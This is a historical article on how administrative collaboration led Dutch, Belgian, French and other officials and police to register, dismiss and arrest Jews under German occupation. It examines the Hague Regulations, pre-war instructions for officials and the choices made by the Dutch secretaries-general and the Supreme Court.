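# Why civil servants and police carried out Nazi policy in occupied Europe

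## Who ruled the occupied countries, and what did they need from local officials?

Between 1940 and 1945 Germany occupied or controlled most of Europe, and in the west and north it governed largely through the officials already in place. Ministry heads, town clerks, policemen and railway staff in the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Norway, Denmark and Hungary kept working under German supervision, and many of them were not Nazis. In all of these countries except Denmark, their work came to include persecuting Jews. They kept the registers, dismissed Jewish colleagues, made many of the arrests and ran trains towards the camps in occupied Poland. This is called administrative collaboration, which means carrying out an occupier's measures as part of one's ordinary official duties, whatever one thinks of its ideology.

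In Poland, the Germans pushed the existing authorities aside and ruled by terror, as the historians Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller note in *General Introduction Part II*, a comparison of France, Belgium and the Netherlands for the European Holocaust Research Infrastructure. In the west, by contrast, the Germans wanted public order and working factories for the war effort, and they had neither the staff nor the money to run whole countries themselves.

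### How Germany controlled each country

The Netherlands came under a civil administration, headed by a Nazi Party governor. The queen and her ministers had fled to London in May 1940, and Hitler made the Austrian Nazi Arthur Seyss-Inquart Reich Commissioner, answerable directly to him. Four commissioners-general, all committed Nazis, supervised the Dutch secretaries-general, the highest permanent civil servants, who now ran the ministries without ministers. One of the four, Hanns Rauter, also commanded the SS and the German police in the country and took his orders from Heinrich Himmler, the head of both. Hitler chose a party man over a general because the Nazis regarded the Dutch as a Germanic people who would in time become Nazis themselves.

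Norway had come under a Reich Commissioner a month earlier, in April 1940. Josef Terboven held the post throughout the occupation. In February 1942 he allowed Vidkun Quisling, the leader of Norway's small fascist party, to head a Norwegian government beneath him. Norwegian policemen and clerks then received their instructions from unelected Norwegian ministers.

Belgium and occupied France came under military administrations, run by army generals, because the army meant to invade Britain from there. In Brussels, General Alexander von Falkenhausen was in command and Eggert Reeder ran the administration. Belgium's ministers had fled too, and its secretaries-general ran the ministries as their Dutch colleagues did. Reeder had to put up with the Sipo-SD, the German security police and SS intelligence service, which organised the deportations and reported to Berlin, not to him. The historian Laurence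 Schram, in *A ghetto without walls*, describes a long struggle between them over how to carry out the deportations. Reeder did not object to the deportations themselves, but he wanted to spare Belgian feelings so that Belgian offices would go on cooperating.

France kept its own government after the armistice of June 1940, which left the south unoccupied. Marshal Philippe Pétain's ministers settled there, in the town of Vichy, abolished parliamentary rule and claimed authority over French officials in both zones. The Germans accepted this claim because it suited them. Article 3 of the armistice, reproduced in WW2DB's *Franco-German Armistice*, obliged the French government to tell all its officials in the occupied zone to obey the German commanders' regulations and cooperate "in a correct manner". A French prefect (the state's chief official in each department) who did as the Germans asked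 was therefore also obeying his own government. German troops took over the south in November 1942, but the Vichy government stayed in place.

Denmark had the lightest regime. Its king, parliament, cabinet and courts continued after the invasion of April 1940, and Germany set up no formal occupation authority, according to a prosecutor in a trial transcript held by the Nuremberg Trials Project. German diplomats pressed their demands on Danish ministers, who could bargain. This arrangement lasted until 29 August 1943, when the German military commander took direct control after the Danish cabinet refused to make further concessions.

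Hungary was Germany's ally and had passed its own anti-Jewish laws before the war. German troops occupied it only in March 1944. The head of state, Regent Miklós Horthy, remained in office and appointed a government acceptable to Berlin. The ministries, county administrations and gendarmerie (the rural police) stayed intact under the new government.

### A shortage of Germans

German officials called the arrangement in the west *Aufsichtsverwaltung*, or supervisory administration. The occupier left the country's own administration in place, gave it orders and monitored its work. Werner Best, an SS lawyer who headed the administrative department of the military command in Paris and later became Germany's plenipotentiary in Denmark, developed the idea into a theory. He wanted to achieve every necessary end with the least possible supervision. Arne Radtke-Delacor, in *Die »gelenkte Wirtschaft«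 in Frankreich*, a study of the managed economy under the occupation, finds that the Germans had two motives. They wanted to save staff, and they hoped that French people would accept German orders more readily from French officials.

Relying on local officials let Germany govern with few of its own. Radtke-Delacor counts about 1,500 German administrative officials at the start for more than 20 million people in occupied France, about one for every 13,000 inhabitants. A third of them worked at the Paris headquarters. In Denmark, according to Best's 1941 survey, 89 officials supervised 3.8 million people. The Netherlands had the most of the three, with about 2,000 officials under Seyss-Inquart according to the German teaching site Lernen aus der Geschichte, for a population of around nine million. Even that was far too few to keep a population register or run a school system. The number in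 France fell after transfers to the eastern front began at the end of 1941, and by the summer of 1944 only 1,180 officials covered nearly the whole country.

In France, the Germans placed these few people alongside the French hierarchy. *Nazi players and Institutions in the Context of the Spoliations in France*, a study from the French national institute for art history (INHA), describes a German field command next to each prefecture in the occupied zone and a district command next to almost every subprefecture. An order could go from Paris to the field command, then to the prefect, and from the prefect to mayors and police stations. The Germans needed the head of each French office to pass the order on, but they did not need their own people in the town halls.

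German police were even scarcer relative to their work. According to EHRI's comparison, there were about 7,400 German policemen in France, 4,700 in the Netherlands and 1,800 in Belgium, and all of them had other duties, above all fighting the resistance. France had about 100,000 policemen of its own. The 30,000 in the Paris region alone were four times the German force in the entire country. Germany had no large reserve to send. The Order Police, its uniformed force, had around 310,000 members in 1942 for the Reich and all the occupied territories combined, according to *Many Executors and Few Deniers*, an exhibition text from the German Historical Museum.

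Cases where local help stopped show German dependence on it better than any ratio of German to local personnel. In September 1942, after protests from French church leaders and pressure from the United States, the Vichy government suspended large-scale arrests. The Germans had thirty deportation trains ready for October and used none of them.

Belgium is a partial exception. German military police carried out most of the roundups of Jews there themselves in the summer of 1942, with 1,800 men. A small force could therefore seize thousands of people on its own, at least for some weeks, but its public violence soon drove the remaining Jews into hiding. The Germans also still needed to know where Jews lived, and for that they depended on addresses that Belgian town halls had finished compiling more than a year before.

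### The chain of tasks

Persecution was carried out through a series of administrative tasks, each of which made the next one possible. Quite different kinds of local offices did these tasks, often years apart.

The first job was to define who was a Jew, because prewar Belgian, Dutch and French laws did not use the category. In Belgium, the German military administration issued a definition on 28 October 1940 that covered anyone with three Jewish grandparents, or with two if the person belonged to the Jewish faith. The Germans also defined the category by decree in the Netherlands. But in France, Vichy's ministers wrote their own laws in October 1940 and June 1941 and applied them in both zones.

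Town halls in Belgium and the Netherlands, and prefectures and police offices in France, were then responsible for registering Jews. According to Schram, every Jew over 15 in Belgium had to report to the municipality, where a clerk recorded their address, date and place of birth, occupation, nationality and religion, and the same details for their spouse, children, parents and grandparents. Some municipalities went beyond the order and summoned children as they turned 15, or filled in forms for younger ones. From February 1941 Reeder had copies made for the German services, and he was pleased with how thorough they were. In May 1941 Amsterdam's statistics office drew a map of where Jews lived in the city.

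Ministries, courts, universities and school boards each dismissed their own Jewish staff. In Belgium this affected only about a hundred people, because few Jews there were citizens. The Brussels judiciary and the city's university protested against the dismissals, though they had not protested against the register of Jews.

Local offices mattered less in seizing Jewish property than at any other step, except in France. German agencies handled most of the seizure in Belgium and the Netherlands, though Belgian municipalities issued the posters that marked Jewish shops. The Vichy government wanted to keep the proceeds in French hands, so in March 1941 it founded a department, the Commissariat-General for Jewish Affairs, under the antisemite Xavier Vallat.

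The next step was to mark Jews. In July 1941 Belgian municipalities received instructions to stamp "Jood-Juif" in red on Jews' identity cards. Jews could then be identified and arrested at any routine check or when they collected ration coupons. The yellow star, which the Germans imposed in Belgium and occupied France in June 1942, made them identifiable on the street as well.

Then came the arrests, mostly in roundups, which were planned mass arrests from lists of names and addresses. In July 1942, French police arrested almost 13,000 people in the Paris region, using lists that French offices had compiled from the 1940 and 1941 registrations. The share of arrests made by ordinary local police varied widely between countries. EHRI attributes to them about 24 per cent of the arrests of Jews deported from the Netherlands and puts their part in the Belgian deportations at 17 per cent, mostly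 in Antwerp. For France the figure is at least 61 per cent of the Jews who did not survive, though this includes people who died from the conditions in French-run internment camps.

Transport was the last step. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations from Berlin, ordered the trains for France, Belgium and the Netherlands as a single programme, and each country's railway staff ran them on the national lines. Deportees waited for the trains in transit camps at Drancy outside Paris, Malines in Belgium (in an army barracks) and Westerbork in the Netherlands.

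No office on this list did the whole job, and several did work much like their peacetime work. The Dutch labour camps are the clearest example. In the spring of 1942 lower-ranking Dutch civil servants helped send unemployed Jewish men to work camps in the north and east, which looked like unemployment relief. In early October Rauter had the camps emptied and the men's families taken from their homes, more than 12,000 people in all. Trains took almost all of them to Auschwitz within the month. They were about an eighth of everyone deported from the Netherlands.

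### Administrative and ideological collaboration

Some officials wanted a Nazi victory. The Germans promoted such ideological collaborators, who served the occupier because they shared its aims. Gerard Romsée, a Flemish collaborator who had become secretary-general of the Belgian interior ministry in March 1941, issued the order for the red stamp. He also pressed municipalities to report Jews who failed to appear. His Dutch counterpart, Karel Frederiks, had held his post since before the war and was not a Nazi. When Rauter told him in March 1942 that Dutch Jews were no longer the Dutch civil service's concern, Frederiks protested in private and stayed in office.

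The distinction is about motive, and it classifies people better than acts. Romsée's order was ideological, but the clerks who applied the stamps mostly treated it as they would have treated any ministry circular. The distinction is even harder to apply in France, where an official who applied the anti-Jewish laws of 1940 was enforcing a programme that his own government had adopted for its own reasons. Only some of what he did was a German measure.

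Ideological collaborators were willing to help the Germans, but there were few of them. Ordinary officials were numerous and knew their districts, and the public was used to obeying them, but they could tire of the work. In September 1942 the Germans used regular Dutch police for house-to-house arrests in the evenings. After a few weeks the police had become so reluctant that the Germans replaced them with special units of Dutch Nazis. Many Dutch and Belgian administrators stayed on partly to keep ideological collaborators from taking their posts.

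### What officials could know

A clerk who registered Jews in the autumn of 1940 could not have known that he was preparing a mass murder, because no one had yet decided on one. The historian Bart van der Boom notes on Oxford University Press's blog that until the summer of 1941 the perpetrators themselves pictured the end of the Jews as expulsion to some uninhabitable place, where many would die over time. But the clerk could know that the measure singled out citizens by descent and that his country's constitution forbade this. The Dutch and Belgian secretaries-general at first raised this objection and also cited the Hague Regulations, the 1907 treaty rules on what an occupying army may do.

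Ignorance became harder to maintain in the Netherlands from February 1941, when German police seized more than 400 young Jewish men in Amsterdam in front of many witnesses and sent them to concentration camps, most of them to Mauthausen in Austria. All but one died. By the summer of 1942 Dutch Jews knew that being sent to Mauthausen meant death, and the German police threatened to send anyone there who ignored a call-up for "work in the East".

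The evidence about that destination is more mixed. From the summer of 1942, the illegal press, Dutch broadcasts from London and the exiled Queen Wilhelmina all spoke of mass murder or extermination. Van der Boom studied 164 Dutch wartime diaries to see how people understood such words. Sixty-seven of the diarists used them for the fate of the Jews, but two thirds of those 67 also expected the deportees to live in camps and work, and none clearly wrote that the Germans would kill them on arrival. Etty Hillesum, a young Jewish woman in Amsterdam, wrote in July 1942 that the Germans were out to destroy the Jews completely, yet in the same days she was planning which sandals to take and worrying about toothache in the camp. Van der Boom concludes in his 2017 article *The Auschwitz reservation* that people may have grasped the genocidal intent without understanding what "annihilation" meant in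 practice.

Critics in the Netherlands, including the historian Evelien Gans, have sharply criticised his work, as the Duitsland Instituut in Amsterdam reported. It is also limited as evidence about officials, because he studied diarists, and a police inspector or a railway planner saw things that most diarists did not. In August 1942 French authorities in the unoccupied zone handed over old people and children along with the adults. In early 1943 the Germans in the Netherlands emptied Jewish hospitals, old people's homes and orphanages. Anyone who took part in such a transport had reason to doubt that its purpose was labour, even if he had never heard of a gas chamber.

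In 1942 an official could reasonably be unsure how the deportees would die, but had much less reason to doubt that a great many of them would. Hungarian officials had even less reason for doubt, because the Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination of the Jews in December 1942, more than a year before those officials began work on the deportations in the spring of 1944.

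## What did international law and pre-war instructions tell officials to do?

An official who doubted in 1940 whether he should carry out a German order could look to a treaty on military occupation that his country had accepted. The Belgian and Dutch governments had also written instructions before the war for officials working under occupation. As a rule, both told officials to stay at work, but they also set limits, and the anti-Jewish measures went beyond them.

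### What the treaty required

The Hague Regulations, annexed to the *Laws and Customs of War on Land (Hague, IV)* (1907), treat an occupier's power as a fact rather than a right. Under Article 43, the occupying army must do what it can to restore and maintain public order and public life, and must respect the country's existing laws "unless absolutely prevented". Article 44 bars it from forcing inhabitants to give information about their own side's army, and Article 45 from making them swear allegiance. Article 46 requires it to respect family honour and rights, people's lives, religious convictions and worship, and private property, which it may not confiscate.

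All four articles bind the occupier but do not say what local officials owe in return, so lawyers had to infer it. According to the Belgian legal historian Herman Van Goethem (2006), in *La convention de La Haye, la collaboration administrative en Belgique*, they usually reasoned that an army that has to keep courts, schools and food supplies running needs officials who behave "correctly" towards it. On this reading, only soldiers should fight, and the treaty makes no provision for civil resistance.

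This left unclear what an official should do when the occupier ordered something that national law forbade. On a broad reading, he had to carry out any order the treaty permitted, even if it broke national law, while on a narrow reading he could carry out the order only where national law allowed it.

### How Belgium arrived at the broad reading

Germany had already occupied Belgium once, from 1914 to 1918. In August 1914 the Belgian government asked officials to keep working if the invader did not object. The Germans could not demand an oath, so in December they asked for a written promise instead. Prosecutors, for example, had to promise to continue their work loyally and do nothing that might harm the German administration. Some refused to sign until the Belgian government, by then in exile at Le Havre in France, advised them to.

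On 20 May 1916 the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest court, turned this practice into doctrine. The case concerned a German ordinance that set up administrative tribunals, which the Belgian court system did not have. Parliament had approved the Hague Convention through the *Loi du 25 mai 1910 qui approuve les conventions et la déclaration* (1910). The judges reasoned that, because of this statute, Belgian law itself required obedience to German orders issued under Article 43, even when an order contradicted another Belgian law. Each official also had to help apply such orders within his own duties. The judges added that Belgian courts could not examine whether the Germans had stayed within Article 43.

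The last point removed almost every limit, since no Belgian court could then rule that an order had gone too far. Lawyers criticised it strongly, and the Court abandoned it in December 1918, a month after the war ended. Even in 1916, the Court's chief prosecutor, Georges Terlinden, had allowed one exception, that judges might collectively refuse to sit. They did so early in 1918. The Germans replaced the Belgian courts with their own, and the country's administration fell into deep disorder.

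The police had cooperated extensively under the same doctrine. In Brussels they guarded the German army's routes and replaced German posters that people had torn down. Later they enforced German rules on food supply and the black market, and German courts used police reports to impose heavy fines and prison sentences of up to a year. Orderly food supply was good for Belgians, as the Germans kept pointing out, but it was also good for the Germans. Most of the difficult orders similarly served both.

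By the end of 1916, the Germans and Belgians had agreed in practice on one exception to the broad reading, which was that Belgians did not have to do the occupier's political work. In March 1916 the Brussels prosecutors released a man whom the Germans wanted, probably for anti-German activity. Barthélémi Jottrand, a senior prosecutor, defended the release in a letter to the German governor-general, Moritz von Bissing. He wrote that officials remained in post for the sake of the population, not the occupier, and that their oath to the king forbade them to hand over compatriots wanted on political or military grounds. Von Bissing largely gave way that October. Belgian police still had to assist German courts, but not in cases that were plainly political or military.

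### The Belgian mobilisation booklet

In the 1930s Belgian governments planned for a second occupation on the model of the first. A civil mobilisation booklet issued to officials in 1936 contained the full text of the Hague Convention. Under its instructions on conduct towards the enemy, on page 16, officials were not to resist the invader, and those ordered to stay were to be guided by Articles 42 to 56 of the Hague Regulations. They could sign a promise like the one of 1914 if the occupier asked for it, but they could not cite a refusal to sign as a reason for leaving. On 10 May 1940, the day of the invasion, parliament passed a law obliging almost all officials and judges to stay.

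Under the rules at the end of the page, officials had to stop work if the occupier tried to impose acts "incompatible with their duties of loyalty to the fatherland". They also had to refer such cases to their superiors and follow the superiors' written orders, which relieved them of criminal liability. The booklet gave no examples of a disloyal act, so each official had to decide for himself what counted as one. The duty to stop work could also conflict with the duty to follow written orders. A gendarme who had concluded that an arrest was disloyal would still have had to make it if his chief ordered it in writing.

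On 12 June 1940 the secretaries-general accepted the broad reading. They agreed with the German military administration that German ordinances issued within the Hague Convention would have the same force as Belgian laws. But some officials held to the narrow reading from the start. Jean Vossen, then secretary-general of the interior, learned that the Germans had ordered gendarmes in Charleroi to search homes for firearms from 1 July 1940. He sent the Germans a list of the Belgian laws that this would break. When they summoned him, he said that if they insisted he would resign, as his booklet required. They dropped the demand, and Vossen kept his post until February 1941.

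The rule about written orders worked much less well. In the summer of 1941 some gendarmes objected to arresting communists for the Germans. General von Falkenhausen replied on 24 July that Belgian police had to carry out his decisions even if Belgian law gave no basis for them, which was the broad reading in its plainest form. He then made a large concession, saying that German police would make any arrests that Belgian police had scruples about.

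The commander of the gendarmerie, Colonel Oscar Dethise, wanted to know which half of this letter to follow. In August he asked Romsée, Vossen's successor, and Gaston Schuind, the secretary-general of justice, for a written order, and reminded Schuind of page 16. Neither replied, though Schuind consulted the government's legal advisers. They concluded in February 1942 that police should not take part in measures that mainly served the occupier's military or political interests, and should ask their superiors when in doubt. Schuind and Romsée did not circulate this opinion. The booklet's instructions depended on superiors answering when subordinates asked. By putting nothing in writing, superiors avoided responsibility and left the decision to local officials. This lasted until November 1942, when Belgian authorities, including the Antwerp prosecutor, opposed any help with arrests.

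### The Dutch Instructions of May 1937

The Dutch cabinet also drew up rules, the Instructions of May 1937, but few officials knew them. According to the historian Rob Bakker (2020), in *De Jodenvervolging werd geen onderwerp van de ambtenarenzuivering*, the government marked them secret and sent them to the ministries, the heads of the provinces and the mayors of all 1,054 municipalities. This secrecy made them of little use to registry clerks and constables. Most administrators first read them, with some surprise, when the Netherlands surrendered in May 1940.

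Article 1 of the 31 articles in the pre-war instructions required officials to stay at their posts in the interest of the population and do their work as well as possible, unless staying would benefit the enemy much more than the country's own people. It became by far the best known article because it supported what most officials did anyway.

Bakker argues that the anti-Jewish measures met this condition, since they harmed Dutch citizens and brought the population no benefit. That is true of the measures, but the test in Article 1 concerned the overall effect of staying in office and included no separate protection for minorities. A mayor who also organised food distribution and kept Dutch Nazis out of the town hall could honestly conclude that his presence did more good than harm, even though a small minority suffered all of the harm.

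Article 7 of the Instructions repeated the Hague protections for family, religion and worship. Article 20 prohibited fairly large deportations, whether to punish people, coerce them or put them to work elsewhere. The Instructions were clear about deportation, though many officials later complained that they were vague. Even an official who completely believed the German cover story of "work in the East" was dealing with a deportation that Article 20 prohibited.

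The Instructions were less clear about what an official should do next. Bakker says they gave definite guidance on several matters, including the rejection of deportation, but the two articles he quotes only limit what the occupier may do. A clerk had to work out for himself that he should not help the occupier exceed those limits. Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, held that a subordinate who disagreed with an order should get protection from his superior. As in Belgium, this dealt with the subordinate's liability but left the order in force.

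### What London added

The exiled governments had reason to fill these gaps but were slow to do so. On 20 May 1940 the Dutch prime minister, Dirk Jan de Geer, told officials by radio from London to stay at their posts and work with the occupier in the national interest. Kennis van de Overheid's *Ambtenaar in oorlogstijd* (2020) points out that this instruction left officials to decide where cooperation ended and collaboration began.

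A detailed answer came more than three years later, from inside the occupied country. Two senior officials who had lost their posts, L.H.N. Bosch van Rosenthal and M.L. van Holthe tot Echten, and the law professor J. Verzijl drafted a Commentary on the Instructions. It listed the matters in which officials must never cooperate, including forced labour, hostage-taking and the persecution of the Jews (the subject of Article 8). De Geer's successor, Pieter Gerbrandy, announced on the radio that the government agreed with it, and it was broadcast from London on 2 and 21 October 1943. The Commentary had no visible effect. By Bakker's count, the Germans deported another 16,000 Jews from the Netherlands after the broadcasts. About 102,000 were killed in all, and for most of them the guidance would have come too late even if every official had followed it.

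Belgian guidance from London came somewhat earlier but dealt with a different problem, changes to the country's institutions. In 1941 the lawyer Paul Baelde warned the mayor of Antwerp several times about London's broadcasts, from which he inferred that the secretaries-general's changes to national institutions had no legal force. Under the penal code, anyone who "maliciously" helped the enemy transform the country's institutions faced fifteen to twenty years' forced labour. The Belgian government tightened this provision by decree-law in December 1942 (Van Goethem gives the date as September), replacing "maliciously" with "knowingly" with effect from 1 January 1943.

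The change of one word mattered a good deal because an official could no longer answer that he had meant well and had only wanted to prevent something worse. It was now enough that he had known what he was doing. But the article dealt with institutions, not Jews, and it took effect more than three months after the big roundups of August and September 1942.

### Could officials rely on the treaty?

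After the war, officials could make a serious legal case for what they had done. The Hague Regulations provided for public life to continue, and officials could argue that a working administration kept people fed and protected them from worse. The country's highest court had held that officials must apply the occupier's orders, and their own governments had told them to stay. Belgians had also seen in 1918 what happened when an institution walked out. Bakker (2020), in *Ambtelijk verzet tegen Jodenvervolging was zeldzaam en opvallend*, accepts that the Hague Regulations allowed the Dutch authorities to combat resistance. A constable could hardly settle points of international law at someone's door. Antwerp's police had been fetching people for German courts since 1940, often without knowing the reason, which was also normal under Belgian procedure.

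This is a good defence for most routine government work, but not for the anti-Jewish measures, because even the broad reading covered only orders that complied with the treaty, including Article 46. The German ordinances of October 1940 in Belgium defined Jews largely by religious affiliation, barred them from professions such as law and teaching, and threatened those who disobeyed with confiscation of their property. Van Goethem concludes that the ordinances violated Article 46's protections of both religion and property. If so, neither the treaty nor the agreement of June 1940 obliged Belgian officials to help carry them out.

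Article 46 was also a stronger ground for objecting than the national constitution. The Germans could answer a constitutional protest by claiming that circumstances "absolutely prevented" them from respecting Belgian law. Article 46 contains no such exception, and Reeder had told the secretaries-general on 5 June 1940 that the Hague Convention would be the basis of his administration. Yet the government's legal advisers relied on the constitution alone in their opinion of November 1940, and Van Goethem finds the same omission throughout Belgium until 1942. Belgian officials knew how to use the convention in other matters. When the Germans forced officials over 60 to retire, the mayor of Brussels, Joseph Van de Meulebroeck, put up a public notice in June 1941 declaring that this violated the convention.

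A German lawyer could have replied that the ordinances concerned descent, not belief, and that registration deprived no one of anything. In the autumn of 1940, that argument might have been somewhat persuasive as a defence of registration. It did not justify the threat of confiscation, and it was hopeless by 1942, when the police were taking whole families from their homes.

It is harder to judge whether the Germans would have given way. Charles Collard, chief prosecutor at the Brussels court of appeal, wrote in August 1941 that they had so far given way every time Belgian authorities refused to make such arrests. But those refusals did not concern the persecution of Jews, which mattered far more to Berlin than a search for firearms in Charleroi. They are also weaker evidence for the Netherlands, which was under a German civil administration.

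Dutch officials at least had the substance of Article 46 in their own Instructions, but this made little difference when the Germans ordered the registration of Jews in January 1941. Bakker records in *Boekhouders van de Holocaust* that the secretaries-general and the provincial and local administrators thought the occupier was entitled to impose registration.

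## How did Dutch officials and police come to register, dismiss and arrest Jews?

The Dutch secretaries-general had been dealing with anti-Jewish orders for more than four months when the order to register Jews arrived in January 1941. The first order concerned only appointments and promotions, and the Germans wanted it kept quiet. Two years later, Amsterdam policemen were taking Jewish families from their homes in the evening.

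The secretaries-general had settled on cooperation before any of these orders came. On 17 May 1940 one of them, Max Hirschfeld, told the German consul-general in Amsterdam that they were ready for the "most loyal" cooperation, according to *Nederlandse ambtenaren voerden de Jodenvervolging nauwgezet uit* (Bakker, 2020). Their one condition was not having to work under a member of the NSB, the Dutch Nazi party. The departing ministers had left them some room to refuse, telling them to look after the country and resign if things went too far, according to the publisher's summary *De tien van Den Haag* (Boom).

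Stephan Steinmetz's *De tien van Den Haag* (2025) draws on minutes, diaries and post-war interrogations to reconstruct what the ten men knew at the time. Some justified staying by citing the ministers' wish that they do so, and others by citing food supply, schools, jobs and public order. They also told one another that an NSB man would replace almost anyone who left. Daily work with the Germans made staying easier. NL Times' *Dutch officials cooperated closely with German occupiers during WWII* (2023) describes doctoral research by the historian Gert Jan van Setten, who found that each ministry had several dozen German supervisors. Most were competent professionals who respected their Dutch colleagues and helped them keep NSB members out. Van Setten did not study the persecution of the Jews, but the orders for it came through the same offices.

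### The ban on appointing Jews

The issue first came up on 12 August 1940, when the secretaries-general learned that the Germans had turned down a man for the pilotage service because his wife was "not Aryan". Some wanted to take a stand, but the chairman, Aarnout Snouck Hurgronje of Foreign Affairs, thought an official protest undesirable and wanted the Germans to put such restrictions in a decree, as the historian Jacques Presser (1965) records in *Ondergang*. Presser was a Jewish teacher at an Amsterdam grammar school and lost his post that autumn.

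On 28 August the German Commissioner-General for Administration and Justice, Friedrich Wimmer, ordered the secretaries-general to make sure that no one "of Jewish blood" received a public appointment or promotion. One Jewish grandparent was enough to exclude a candidate. (Jewish Virtual Library's *Removal of Jews from Dutch Government and Public Bureaucracies* calls the order oral, but Presser quotes from a letter.) Two days later the secretaries-general decided to answer that they would have to accept the order, though reluctantly, since the Netherlands had no "Jewish question". They agreed not to publish it, but warned Wimmer that it would become public anyway, because so many people would have to know of it, and would anger the population.

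The secretaries-general did not notice until 4 September that they had forgotten the constitution. Article 5 made every Dutch citizen eligible for public office, and all of them except Frederiks, the secretary-general of the interior, interpreted this as broadly as possible. They found it impossible to cooperate with the order "in this form" and resolved to tell Wimmer so. This was the firmest position they took that autumn, but their own staff soon worked around it. On 10 September a department head at Frederiks's ministry wrote to a senior German official that he had consulted the Nuremberg Laws, Germany's race laws of 1935, and asked whether the Dutch rules should follow their definition of a Jew as closely as possible. On 18 September Frederiks told Wimmer that the ministries needed guidelines on who was of Jewish blood, and enclosed a set he had already sent to his colleagues.

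The Germans had meanwhile dealt with the constitutional objection through a decree of 13 September, which allowed them to regulate the position of state employees and depart from existing law where necessary. On 30 September Frederiks sent out the ban in a circular to the provinces. It covered honorary posts, almost all schools and any private body in which the state had a share. Officials who married a Jew faced immediate dismissal. Under the circular, anyone who knew of no grandparent who had ever belonged to the Jewish community did not count as Jewish.

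No one had lost his job under the rule, but it had given the ministries a definition of a Jew and a reason to ask about people's grandparents. Both were useful to the Germans for what they wanted next.

### The Aryan declaration

In mid-September the Germans had asked for an overview of all Jewish public employees. The secretaries-general themselves chose to collect this information by giving every public employee a form, which became the Aryan declaration. Dineke de Groot, the present head of the Dutch Supreme Court, describes this choice in her lecture *Learning Lessons*, drawing on Steinmetz's research. Frederiks asked for the results by 1 November and wanted a return even from bodies that employed no Jews. He later requested totals even from the boards of peat polders, the small authorities that drained land where people had dug peat.

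Local authorities then passed the forms to their own staff. In Amsterdam, the mayor and aldermen sent them to the heads of public schools on 18 October and wanted them back by the 26th. Each employee received one copy of form A and two of form B. Employees with no Jewish grandparents signed A, and those with one or more handed in B, according to Joods Monument's *Aryan Declaration*. Jews also had to name their parents and grandparents and state their income and assets, according to a short chronicle entry, *Ariërverklaring overheidspersoneel*.

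More than 200,000 people worked in public service, and Bakker counts fewer than ten who refused to sign. That figure probably leaves out private schools. Presser mentions a Christian school in The Hague where the teachers refused as a group, and the Amsterdam Lyceum, which never returned its forms. Including these schools would not change the proportion much.

People signed for different reasons. A Christian teachers' organisation told members who asked for advice that they also stated their religion in the census every ten years. A Jewish official at the finance ministry begged a non-Jewish colleague to sign because a refusal would make things harder for the Jews. The colleague wrote to his superior then that they would one day be deeply ashamed of their conduct. One secretary-general later regretted signing, but said it had rather fitted the atmosphere of the time. According to a note from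 those weeks, people signed because no one in authority had told them not to.

At Leiden University a group of professors tried to solve this problem by acting together. Those who wanted to refuse, among them the international lawyer Benjamin Telders, agreed to do so if at least 25 of them were still willing. Otherwise they would sign under protest with the rest, because they thought that only a united front might impress the Germans. Only eighteen were still willing, so they signed, and sixty professors in all signed a protest that Telders had written. Rudolph Cleveringa, dean of the law faculty, later called this reasoning wrong and naive. Bakker found fewer than eighteen open refusals in the entire public service.

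The secretaries-general understood the purpose of the form. On 7 October 1940, while the forms were on their way, they discussed the dismissal of Jewish officials. According to the minutes that Bakker quotes, several of them said that they could hardly go on working with the Germans if Jewish officials were dismissed, and that the population would lose its last trust in them if they stayed. Snouck Hurgronje replied that they could protect Dutch interests only by staying and that resignation would be disastrous. His view prevailed. The common account that Dutch officials walked into a trap one small step at a time is therefore only partly true, because their leaders could see the next step that October and argued about it.

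### The Supreme Court

Many officials looked to the Supreme Court for an example. Its president, Lodewijk Visser, was Jewish and had spoken out against Nazi race law since the 1930s. On 17 October Telders wrote to him that the declaration began a very serious breach of the limits on an occupier's power. Telders urged the Court not to put expediency or formalism above the principle.

The judges met and decided to sign, reasoning that the declaration did not conflict with international law. They knew that the Germans wanted it in order to dismiss Jewish officials, including the Court's own president, Visser. This account comes from Ras, the Court's president in 1988, quoted by a later president, Geert Corstens (2011), in *De Hoge Raad en de Tweede Wereldoorlog*. Wimmer had warned that Visser would immediately suffer unpleasant consequences if the judges protested, so they had some reason to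 fear for him. The Germans suspended Visser anyway, with effect from 23 November, and the Court still said nothing. Corstens observes that the threat does not fully explain this second silence. The Germans dismissed Visser from 1 March 1941, a few months before he would have retired. According to de Groot, his colleagues' signatures hurt him more than the dismissal did.

The Court did protest on other occasions, for instance when the Germans dismissed appeal judges in Leeuwarden who would not send convicts to a notorious camp. It also successfully refused to cooperate with the forced-labour programme. But it addressed its protests only to the Germans, so town clerks and police inspectors never learned that the country's highest judges had objected. Corstens considers the lack of a strong public protest the Court's great failing.

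On 12 January 1942 the Court went further and ruled that German decrees had the force of Dutch statutes and that Dutch judges could not test them against the Hague Regulations. Belgium's highest court had taken a similar position in 1916 and abandoned it two years later. The Dutch ruling had a legal basis, since until 1953 the Court could overturn judgments only for violating a statute, not a treaty. Its practical effect was still bad, because an official who suspected that an anti-Jewish decree broke international law now knew that no Dutch court would confirm this.

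### The dismissals

The completed forms showed the authorities whom to dismiss. The chronicle entry puts the number of Jews in public service at 2,535. On 4 November 1940 Wimmer instructed the secretaries-general to remove them at once, with their pay to continue until the Germans made a final arrangement.

The secretaries-general argued mainly about the wording. On 15 November they agreed to say that Jewish staff were "provisionally relieved" of their duties by order of the Reich Commissioner. Three days later they dropped "provisionally". Yet in a letter of protest to Seyss-Inquart, nine of them said that the order had caused them a serious conflict of conscience and that they had decided to carry it out because it was a temporary measure to keep public order. Seyss-Inquart sent a brief acknowledgement.

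The Germans readily supported the fiction that the arrangement was temporary. At a press conference, their spokesmen said it was a terrible misunderstanding to think it permanent, since a permanent arrangement would exceed the limits of the law of occupation even on the broadest interpretation. By that standard, Visser's dismissal three months later was illegal. But J.P.A. François, the secretaries-general's own adviser on international law, argued in a handbook that the dismissals were lawful because the Nazis' "pathological aversion" to Jews made it impossible for the two groups to work together, reasoning that could justify almost any persecution if the occupier hated its victims enough.

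Frederiks tried to limit the damage. In early December he objected that the order did not cover elected members of local councils. The Germans answered the next day that many mayors had already applied it to council members too, and asked what Frederiks wanted. His own subordinates had complied so readily that he had no argument left. Later that month he proposed exceptions for Jewish officials who had shown outstanding courage in the fighting of May 1940. If someone had recommended such a man for a decoration, Frederiks would consider raising his case with the Germans.

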